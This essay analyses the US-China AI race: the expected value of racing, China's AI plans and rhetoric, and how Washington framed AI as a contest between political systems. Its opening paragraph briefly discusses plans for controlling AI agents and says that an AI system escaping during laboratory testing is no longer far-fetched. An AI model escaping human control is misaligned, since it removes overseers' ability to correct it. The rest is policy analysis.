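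Other replies questioned whether the race is suicidal. One reader with his own plan for controlling AI agents argued that such plans could work, though he did not think this justified rushing. As long as control seems possible, governments will be tempted to try. A government might also race to build a dangerous system just to study it in a laboratory before its enemies had one. Persuading officials that the system was dangerous could make them race harder, unless they also believed it would escape. Since the Hugging Face attack, escape during testing is no longer far-fetched.

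The deepest disagreement is over whether losing control is more likely than permanent dictatorship. One reader pointed out that the two are connected, because a dictator needs to control the AI:

**chance of permanent dictatorship = chance that people keep control × chance of dictatorship if they do**

Suppose two people both think that permanent dictatorship is 80 per cent likely if humans keep control. One puts the chance of keeping control at 90 per cent, which makes the overall chance of dictatorship by this route 72 per cent, while the other puts it at 10 per cent, which makes the overall chance only 8 per cent. Only the first has a strong reason to care which country leads in AI, even though they have the same opinion of dictators and the Chinese government.

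Tegmark replied that even someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction should not build a system without a convincing plan to control it. He argued that such a person would do better to develop controllable AI and rely on nuclear deterrence, as countries do now. His argument is weakest in claiming that each government would stop out of self-interest, because leaders might accept some chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was certain defeat by a rival.

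### What other countries would get

Most people are citizens of neither China nor the United States. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), an online post by one of them, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen with human-level AI (AGI) under the Chinese Communist Party or under the US government. The post does not treat it as obvious that the American version would be better.

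Amodei does think outsiders could gain a great deal from AI. He guesses that about half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, or about sixfold in a decade. He stresses that this would take a huge effort and will not happen by default. Under the entente strategy, the benefits also go to countries that support the coalition.

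American generosity towards foreigners can be real yet easy to withdraw. In 2003 President George W. Bush started a programme against AIDS that the US government credits with saving about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the agency that delivered much of this help. Patients in Uganda had no say in electing either president, and elections restrain a government much less in its treatment of people who cannot vote in them.

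Replies to the 2025 post gave outsiders reasons to prefer either a Chinese or an American lead. Some readers expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally, because so much of America's recent growth has gone to the rich. Another reader countered that President Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters could choose a new economic system if AI took their jobs. Several thought the American government would be more open about accidents, which could hurt people anywhere.

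To people outside China and the United States, the two countries' foreign policies may matter more than their constitutions. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* observed that someone living far from both is more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. Another wondered whether China is more peaceful or just weaker. A lead in AI would remove that weakness, so China's past restraint is a poor guide to how it would behave once ahead.

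Other countries may also prefer that neither the United States nor China gets too far ahead. During the Cold War, when the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, the Soviet Union paid instead. A government with two suppliers of advanced AI could bargain in the same way. One reply to the post describes the realistic choice as whether AI arrives in China six to 12 months after it arrives in the United States, or three to six months after. For a country that wants to bargain, the shorter gap could be better, unless it makes both suppliers reckless.

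### When racing is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much these disagreements matter. Give a safe American-led outcome a value of 1, a catastrophe such as loss of control a value of 0, and a safe Chinese-led outcome a value of v. Let p be the chance of catastrophe and q the chance that America leads. The expected value, an average of the outcomes weighted by their chances, is:

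**(1 − p) × [q + (1 − q) × v]**

Suppose racing raises America's chance of leading from 0.7 to 0.9 but doubles the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2. If v is 0.5, holding back is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.765. Racing is worth slightly less, at 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.760.

| Value of a safe Chinese-led outcome (v) | Holding back | Racing | Risk of catastrophe above which racing is no longer worthwhile |
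|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.846 | 0.784 | 13.7 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 19.5 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.684 | 0.736 | 25.7 per cent |
| 0 | 0.630 | 0.720 | 30.0 per cent |
| −0.5 | 0.495 | 0.680 | 41.8 per cent |

With these numbers, racing is better only if v is below about 0.47. A negative v means that a party-led future would be worse than catastrophe, as some people who fear permanent dictatorship believe. The last column shows the highest risk of catastrophe that each view can justify. Even someone who thinks a Chinese-led future is worthless should not race if racing would raise that risk above 30 per cent.

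The example assumes that China and America would be equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If the risk were ten percentage points higher under a Chinese lead, racing would be slightly better when v is 0.5, at 0.755 against 0.750. The example also assumes that America would stay democratic if it led. If there were instead a one in four chance that its lead ended in a dictatorship worth 0.2, an American lead would be worth 0.8 on average, and v would have to be below about 0.38 to justify racing. Someone who values both countries' leads equally, as some non-citizens might, gains nothing from racing and bears the extra risk.

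Much also depends on what China would do if America held back. If China raced anyway, American restraint might lower the risk only from 0.20 to 0.18. With v at 0.5, holding back would then be worth 0.697, compared with 0.760 for racing. Tegmark has described a camp within AI safety that reasons similarly. Its members consider superintelligence inevitable, so they want their own side to build it first.

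People who argue for or against racing rarely say how much worse a Chinese-led future would be, how much risk racing would add, or how much it would improve America's chances of leading. The United States already has better models and far more computing power. If its chance of leading were 0.9 without a race and 0.95 with one, holding back would have the higher expected value, 0.81 against 0.76, even if a Chinese-led future were worth nothing.

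## What is China trying to achieve in AI, and how does it describe the contest?

Whether American restraint would make anyone safer depends partly on what the Chinese government wants from AI. Americans who expect China to race even if the United States holds back often cite a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017.

### From the 2017 plan to AI+

Under the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, China should keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. By 2030 it should also be "the primary" or "a major" world centre of AI innovation, depending on the translation. The Chinese phrase allows both readings, and only the first is clearly a bid for top place. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is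 critical of race framing, gives the goal as becoming "a world leader".

The plan also called for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. President Xi Jinping claimed in July 2026 that China's "core smart economy industries" had already reached that figure. If the two categories match, which is doubtful, China met the target years early, though that would not show that it has the best models.

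In August 2025 the State Council followed with the AI+ Initiative, which is mostly about adoption. Its targets for smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The translator David Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls AI+ an umbrella strategy and lists its six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. Uses within these areas include AI teachers, elderly care, city management and law enforcement.

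Progress towards such targets is hard to check. According to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), information released before a Shanghai conference in July put AI adoption in major Chinese industries above 80 per cent. That figure might include factories that use only one chatbot, in the purchasing department. It is also hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Ding's evidence that Chinese companies have been slow to adopt even cloud computing.

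In their recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), party leaders called for AI+ in every sector and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. They also listed embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

Xi himself gave similar instructions in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to pursue self-reliance in AI and concentrate on applications. In a July 2026 keynote speech, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet (*Full text*, 2026). He asked how people should get along with thinking machines and wanted AI to stay under human control, but did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

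### Is the state racing for transformative AI?

A government racing for transformative AI would give the developers of the most capable models priority for money, chips and talent. Some Chinese labs do want to build such AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. China's leaders know about these ambitions. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi the following month.

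But a company can aim to build AGI without its government sharing that goal. OpenAI's founders set out to do so in 2015, and the US government took little interest for years.

State funds are better evidence of what the government wants. In early 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, and officials announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. The AI fund is worth about $8 billion, to be spent over several years, which is roughly 1 per cent of what Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone. But the funds understate Chinese support, since local governments also subsidise computing power and state banks lend cheaply.

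The army has its own reasons to want AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for combat in which AI finds targets, steers groups of drones and speeds up commanders' decisions. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that American use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had fundamentally changed how wars are fought. He expected that the state with more precise algorithms for finding targets would gain the initiative in battle, according to Dima's *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (2026).

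This is strong evidence that China is competing in military AI but weaker evidence that it is racing to build transformative AI. A targeting system must be fast and reliable, but it does not need to be able to do most expert work. The two goals overlap more in cyber operations, where a better general model can also be a better weapon.

Much of the evidence on the other side concerns money and priorities. Private AI investment in China was less than a twentieth of the American total in 2025. Officials talk at least as much about robots and factories as about frontier models. In November 2025 China's planning agency even warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies making them.

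Labour rulings also suggest that the government does not want AI to replace workers too quickly. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed an employee after automating the collection of map data. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not claim an unforeseeable change in circumstances. Courts have ruled similarly. These decisions show official concern about unemployment, but they do little to restrain frontier research, because they require employers to compensate dismissed workers without limiting the models that developers such as DeepSeek can train.

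China's emphasis on adopting AI is also hard to interpret. A government that did not believe in transformative AI would concentrate on applications, but so might one that badly wanted it and lacked the chips to build it. The Northlines describes fears among China's leaders, before DeepSeek's success, that American export controls would leave the country permanently behind. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that speed is not its first priority, since otherwise it would probably have allowed the purchases.

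The goals of adopting AI and developing transformative AI partly overlap. The science part of AI+ includes automated research and engineering. If Chinese labs applied this to AI, they would be working on recursive self-improvement under a policy that looks like ordinary industrial modernisation.

Outsiders cannot see what Xi and his colleagues privately believe, how the army divides its computing power, or whether the state has asked a lab to do secret work. China's nuclear programme is a precedent. Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided in January 1955 to build a nuclear bomb and did not announce it. By 1964 American satellites had photographed the test site, and the US secretary of state publicly predicted the first test a few weeks before it happened. A very large AI project would also need buildings and power equipment that satellites can see, but the decision to start could stay secret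 for some time. A project that used existing data centres would be harder to spot.

On the public evidence, the Chinese state is competing hard for self-sufficiency and widespread use, and it allows private labs to pursue transformative AI with much less computing power than their American rivals have. That judgement would change if officials took scarce chips from many companies and gave them to one lab, or moved leading researchers into a closed national project. Even under the current arrangement, American companies have to respond to a strong DeepSeek model, whether or not Xi ordered it.

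### A shared good abroad and hostile forces at home

Chinese officials tell foreign audiences that all countries should share AI and that the United States wants to monopolise it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes drawing ideological lines to stop other countries from developing AI, and so in effect rejects the ideological framing common in Washington. It also calls on every country to be prudent about military uses of AI.

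In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for open source, a leading role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries. He objected to "overstretching" national security, a reference to measures such as chip controls. He celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. The G77, the main group of developing countries, has more than 130 members, so this comes to about seven places a year for each. China's free open-weight models are worth far more to these countries than the courses.

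Chinese state media use the same themes to attack the United States. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), from the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, contrasts Xi's initiative with American "militarization" of AI. It cites a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos in offensive cyber missions.

Chen's tone is different in his September article in a journal of China's internet regulator, where he calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that his main worry is "hostile forces" using fake videos, AI-written text and bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He says this could directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security.

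According to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026), Chen also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous advance in hacking, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) introduced the article to foreign readers with a milder headline and a line about technology outpacing the law.

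China's leaders therefore reject talk of a contest between political systems when they address other countries, but at home their security officials assume there is one. That assumption predates the current AI boom. In 2013 a confidential party directive, Document No. 9, warned officials against constitutional democracy, "universal values" and Western ideas of a free press. But the Chinese version of the contest is mainly defensive. Chen fears that AI could help foreigners undermine the party's rule, whereas Amodei's entente strategy would use AI to spread democracy.

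The party's fear of foreign influence also affects negotiations on AI safety. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the *New York Times* that Beijing sees the subject in terms of rivalry and would never trade political security for an international safety agreement, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Gao may be overstating this, since both governments could want to stop an AI system that neither controlled. But Chinese negotiators would probably distrust any agreement that lets foreign inspectors into data centres.

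### Who called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook"?

Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI on 12 September 2026. The phrase dismissing it as a Cold War playbook came from a newspaper, *Global Times*, though secondary accounts often attribute it to "Beijing".

On Sunday *Global Times* ran a Chinese-language commentary whose headline accused America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. Beijing Daily (北京日报) republished it as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), crediting *Global Times*. Some English reports translate *juben*, the script of a play or film, as "script" and others as "playbook". La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) explains that *Global Times* belongs to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The party can influence what *Global Times* prints, but the paper's commentaries are not government statements and are often harsher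 than what diplomats say.

Asked about the essay at a press conference on Monday, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents this government response separately from the remarks of *Global Times*.

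Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrongly reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" of America's pursuit of technological hegemony in AI. The ministry used those words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* shows that the ministry was responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese labs of distillation.

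These distinctions matter for judging whether China would agree to slow down. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, and the commerce ministry had said it was ready for talks between the two governments. The loose version wrongly suggests that the government flatly rejected slowing down.

The commentary objects more to the order of Amodei's steps than to slowing down. It says he wants to "strangle" China first, by banning chip sales, punishing distillation and protecting model weights from theft, and then negotiate a joint slowdown once America is further ahead. The summary is hostile, but Amodei's essay does contain both parts. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the difficulty more neutrally to the Associated Press, asking what Chinese cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States sought it while restricting China's access to the best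 chips.

The "tech right" label is less fair. Zhang Monan, a Chinese policy scholar, had written in China-US Focus in April that a rising right wing in Silicon Valley was working with the Trump administration for deregulation and technological blockades against China. Amodei, by contrast, was asking for outside evaluators and slower development, and Trump dismissed his proposal within two days. The label suits Elon Musk better, and The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that he endorsed the essay.

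### Does China's framing answer American words and controls?

Chinese officials and state media often reply to Washington within a day or two. Most of the examples below come from The Hill's *China accuses US of 'Cold War mentality'*, Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), and National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

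| American action | Chinese reply |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: new chip controls. 12 October: a national security strategy that names China as the main challenger | 13 October: the foreign ministry objects to a "Cold War mentality" |
| 25 March 2025: dozens more Chinese organisations go on the US trade blacklist | 26 March: the state news agency Xinhua accuses Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry |
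| 8 September 2026: three US agencies accuse Chinese labs of distillation | 9 September: the commerce ministry accuses Washington of seeking hegemony and a monopoly on computing power |
| 12 September 2026: Amodei's essay | 13 September: *Global Times* commentary. 14 September: foreign ministry reply |

The timing exaggerates the effect somewhat. Chinese ministries often speak because a reporter has asked about the latest American move, so their answers come soon after it. The wording is also largely standard. In July 2025 the foreign ministry said that a US Senate report on America's global standing, which was not about AI, showed "Cold War thinking", according to People's Daily's *China slams U.S. Senate Democrats report for hyping up China threat* (2025). The ministry uses that phrase for almost any American criticism, so readers can't infer much about AI policy from it.

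American export controls have probably changed what China says about the contest more than the vocabulary it uses. Xinhua argued that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had shattered the illusion that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* quoted a commentator who said that blockades would force Chinese companies to do more of their own research. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* compared the controls to CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which Western countries kept advanced technology from communist states. The comparison has more substance than most because China was one of CoCom's targets.

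China's State Council published its AI goals for 2030 more than five years before the main American restrictions on AI chips, and Chinese leaders have called for technological self-reliance since Mao's time. If Washington dropped its controls and its ideological language, China would still want its own chips and models. It might buy more American technology in the meantime, but Chinese officials have already learned from the controls that Washington can cut off the supply.

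### Who benefits in China?

Chinese framing also serves domestic interests. Chen's warning about hostile forces supports his call for more party control over AI and stricter supervision, which would give his ministry more to do. When officials describe American chips as a dangerous dependence, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers. Praise for open source helps labs whose models are cheap and widely available but not the best.

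China's commerce ministry accused Washington of tying the interests of particular companies to national security. That is a reasonable complaint about some American lobbying, but the ministry was defending companies too. It also objected that American AI firms restrict users by location, although Chinese censors block ChatGPT.

State media have another reason to tell a story of victory over foreign pressure, which is that it makes the party look competent. Liu and Widder compared official texts about DeepSeek with discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Xinhua described a failed blockade, but engineers on Zhihu who admired DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The official story is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that Washington is strangling Chinese AI. A less dramatic possibility than either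 is that controls could slow Chinese labs without stopping them.

Some Chinese state outlets publish more careful criticism. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná argues that American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance reinforce each other even if neither side wants escalation. He adds that race language helps companies, such as OpenAI, argue for data centres and light regulation. Similarly, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both points are fair, but a Chinese academic who wrote as bluntly about what Huawei or the Ministry of State Security gains from the rivalry would be taking a much greater risk.

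## How did AI come to be described in Washington as a contest between political systems?

American critics can write more freely than Chinese ones about who gains from talk of a race. Critics, politicians and executives tend to use the word "race" for three different contests. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers and profits. In a contest for military power, two states compete to build the stronger army and intelligence services. In a contest between political systems, democracy competes with authoritarianism for the right to shape how people live.

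The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) distinguishes the first meaning, a contest between firms, from the version now common in Washington, a contest between whole state-led economies. A government would act differently depending on which contest it thought it was in.

| | Commercial race | Contest for military power | Contest between political systems |
|---|---|---|---|
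| Allies | Customers, and sometimes competitors | Any government with useful territory, chips or money | Other democracies |
| Trade | Sell as widely as possible | Withhold what would strengthen the rival's army | Spread one's own technology and keep the rival's out |
| Safety | Rules add costs, but unsafe products lose customers | Weapons must be reliable, and rivals can agree on limits | Abuses at home weaken the cause, but delay may help the wrong side |
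| When it ends | Never | With a treaty, a stable balance or a decisive victory | When one of the systems changes or collapses |

In May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The exports make sense if the race is for customers or power, since they tie two rich governments to American suppliers. But neither country is a democracy, so if the race is between democracy and authoritarianism, Washington was strengthening the other side.

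The three contests also end differently. In 1972 President Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, signed limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and neither country had to change its form of government first. A truce is harder to defend in a contest between systems, because it leaves the other system in place. The Intercept complained in 2019 that people who wanted America to beat China at AI never defined victory. Since then, a common answer has been that the first country to build AGI wins. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that Washington and Silicon Valley are pursuing AGI while Chinese companies put cheaper, adequate models to use.

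### From Zuckerberg to the National Security Commission

Talk of an AI "arms race" grew after 2017. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects it with China's 2017 national AI plan and Russian President Vladimir Putin's remark, also in 2017, that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. Transformer reports that Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS soon published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the new contest equal to or above the space race.

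Mark Zuckerberg used the commercial version in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, he answered that companies should get special consent for facial recognition, but that Americans still had to be able to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that his notes for the hearing also included a reply in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Neither argument depends much on China's form of government.

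By 2019, politicians were describing AI as a contest between political systems. In the first Democratic presidential debate that year, Pete Buttigieg, then a mayor in Indiana, warned that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI and that its authoritarian model had become an alternative to America's. He wanted more investment at home. The Intercept found it odd to demand more of a technology because a rival uses it for repression. Its article also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who instead compared AI to nuclear weapons. He thought America had been able to set the rules for those weapons because it had led in building them.

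All three versions appear in the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the commission in 2018, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the chief executive of Oracle and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All four companies sell computing services to the government.

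In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and vice chair Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, described China as America's peer in many areas of AI and said the United States must win this strategic competition. They added that "the AI competition is also a values competition", because China's domestic use of AI was a chilling precedent for anyone who cares about liberty. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories, a White House council on technology and easier immigration for skilled workers. They expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending to follow.

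The commission also thought that democratic values should restrain the US government. It recommended risk assessments and audits of federal agencies' AI, and ways for people to seek redress if those systems harm them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm. Abroad, it wanted a technology coalition with allies but also regular high-level talks with China, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* rejected the comparison with the race to the moon.

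Defense One (2021) reported Work's warning that America could lose its military advantage in technology within a decade. That warning and the contrast with Chinese repression have lasted longer in Washington than the proposals for audits.

### "Democratic AI"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior people in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. Transformer describes three ideas that spread among them: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas are mainly about power, but they also raised the stakes of the ideological contest, since a permanent winner could decide how everyone else was governed.

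*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests through the technology they build, which it calls "AI nationalism". One speaker complained that Beijing insists on AI that reinforces the Communist Party's core values. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, accepted that the government had to act but warned senators against China's state-driven approach. This line of argument opposes strict rules because they resemble China's approach as well as because they are expensive.

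Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the contrast between systems his main theme in a *Washington Post* op-ed on 25 July 2024. He called for "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI", as Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists what he wanted:

- strong security measures;
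- more physical infrastructure, such as data centres and power plants;
- a coherent trade policy for AI;
- new ways of setting global norms.

In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman also called for an American-led coalition and said the government was not taking the matter seriously enough. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* interpreted the op-ed as also telling Washington to trust the industry to regulate itself.

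"Democratic AI" can mean AI from a democratic country, AI that voters control, or AI that is available to many people. OpenAI's models clearly meet the first definition. They do not meet the second, because no electorate chooses OpenAI's board or its rules. They partly meet the third, since millions of people use them, but on terms OpenAI sets. Altman's requests mostly promote democratic AI in the first sense. A company in an ordinary commercial race would also have wanted public help with data centres and foreign markets.

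OpenAI tied democracy even more closely to its business in March 2025, when it answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. It described both autocratic governments and layers of law and bureaucracy as threats to people's freedom to benefit from AI. It wanted Washington to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. It also wanted a trade policy that would spread "democratic AI" abroad and keep Chinese systems out of allied countries.

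OpenAI also made a request about copyright, arguing that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not, the race would effectively be over and democratic AI would lose. The *New York Times* was then suing the company for training on its articles, so a rule allowing such training would have helped OpenAI in court. The argument could still be correct, but it would apply equally to a democratic rival with loose copyright rules, such as Japan, whose law allows most AI training on protected works.

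*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites offers to cooperate voluntarily in exchange for lighter regulation as evidence that companies directly link rivalry with China to rules at home. Google has used similar language, saying that "democracies should lead" in the global competition over AI, and has dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### "Winning the race" under Trump

Some preferred to describe the contest in terms of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. On the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter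 with a five-point plan for winning.

Scale AI had obtained a $249 million agreement with the Defense Department in 2022, and Wang had pressed for a larger military AI budget. According to Transformer, he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was presumably counting only some kinds of government or military spending, because private investment was far higher in America.

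The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes the contest as both commercial and military. TRT World quotes its opening claim that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling American AI to friendly countries. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, the administration called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative.

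In its plan, the administration addressed political systems more directly by ordering CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI's study of DeepSeek followed in September 2025. The administration also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", but it did not order a test of whether American models repeat the American government's talking points. Chinese censorship is real, but a general concern for free inquiry would call for testing both countries' models.

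By September 2026 Trump was talking mostly about victory. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared, and he insisted that America was leading China "and all others". Those others include democratic allies, which would be rivals in a contest for markets or power but not in one between democracy and authoritarianism. He also said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, whereas the usual ideological case for an American lead relies on courts, voters and reporters being able to restrain the president.

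Business leaders still describe AI as a contest between political systems, sometimes for local purposes. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor, faces opposition to a nine-gigawatt data centre he plans in Utah. He said on CNN that if Americans wanted China to take over their democracy and free speech, they should stop building data centres. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, acknowledged the dangers of surveillance but argued that Americans would have "far fewer rights" if their country were not in the lead. Such arguments are useful to an unpopular industry. In a Gallup poll that Common Dreams cites, 71 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

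In 2018 Zuckerberg argued only that regulators should not slow American companies, but in August 2026 he wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

### A study of how companies used the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, wrote *When the chips are down* with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a journalist. The paper is dated 28 April 2026 and had not appeared in a journal by October. The journalist had already summarised its argument in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

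The study traces what technology executives said in testimony, advertisements and essays, and compares it with what their companies wanted and what the government did. It concludes that the industry has used the race with China to promote a wide agenda of lighter regulation, military partnerships and export controls.

Zuckerberg's testimony is their early example of an argument against regulation. A later one is an essay by investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety rules and called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". They cite Scale AI and Palantir as examples of military partnerships. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

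The case on export controls is more complicated. The authors connect the Biden administration's policy with Schmidt, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several research institutions. They also cite a WIRED report about officials who had worked together at a Georgetown University think tank (CSET) and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the NSCAI. These links show how an idea could have spread, but they may also exist because people who already agree tend to take jobs in the same places.

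Evidence of this kind shows that companies cited the race when they wanted something. It is weaker evidence of how much difference the argument made. The military AI budget would probably have grown anyway after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the success of ChatGPT. A stronger test would compare the results of similar requests from companies that did and did not mention China.

Transformer cites Biden officials as telling Axios reporters that nothing mattered except beating China. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a longer passage, in which the reporters are paraphrasing the officials ("they basically said") and mention that the officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs.

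Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that works on global catastrophic risks. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the journalist is a resident. Such a funder might welcome criticism of AI companies, but it also supported CSET and RAND, gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. The journalist discloses these connections and names some of the foundation's own grantees among the people who shaped Biden's policy, which is a good sign of independence.

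The authors had strong views before this study. In earlier work, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and argued that the real race to AGI was between mostly American companies. "Fiction" now seems too strong, since Chinese labs are close behind and some of them want AGI. Not all of the authors favour selling China more chips. Hashim's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* criticises the plan to make China dependent on better Nvidia products.

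Other researchers give governments a larger role. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and concluded that officials and policy commentators largely drive the Cold War framing, because they regard AI with both civilian and military uses as vital to national security. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says technology companies and the defence establishment are the loudest supporters of the arms-race idea. Since many people move between the two, as Schmidt did, it is hard to say which persuaded the other.

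### Belief, money or votes

People may have adopted the ideological framing because they believed it, because it was profitable, or because it won votes in both parties. Many probably had more than one of these motives.

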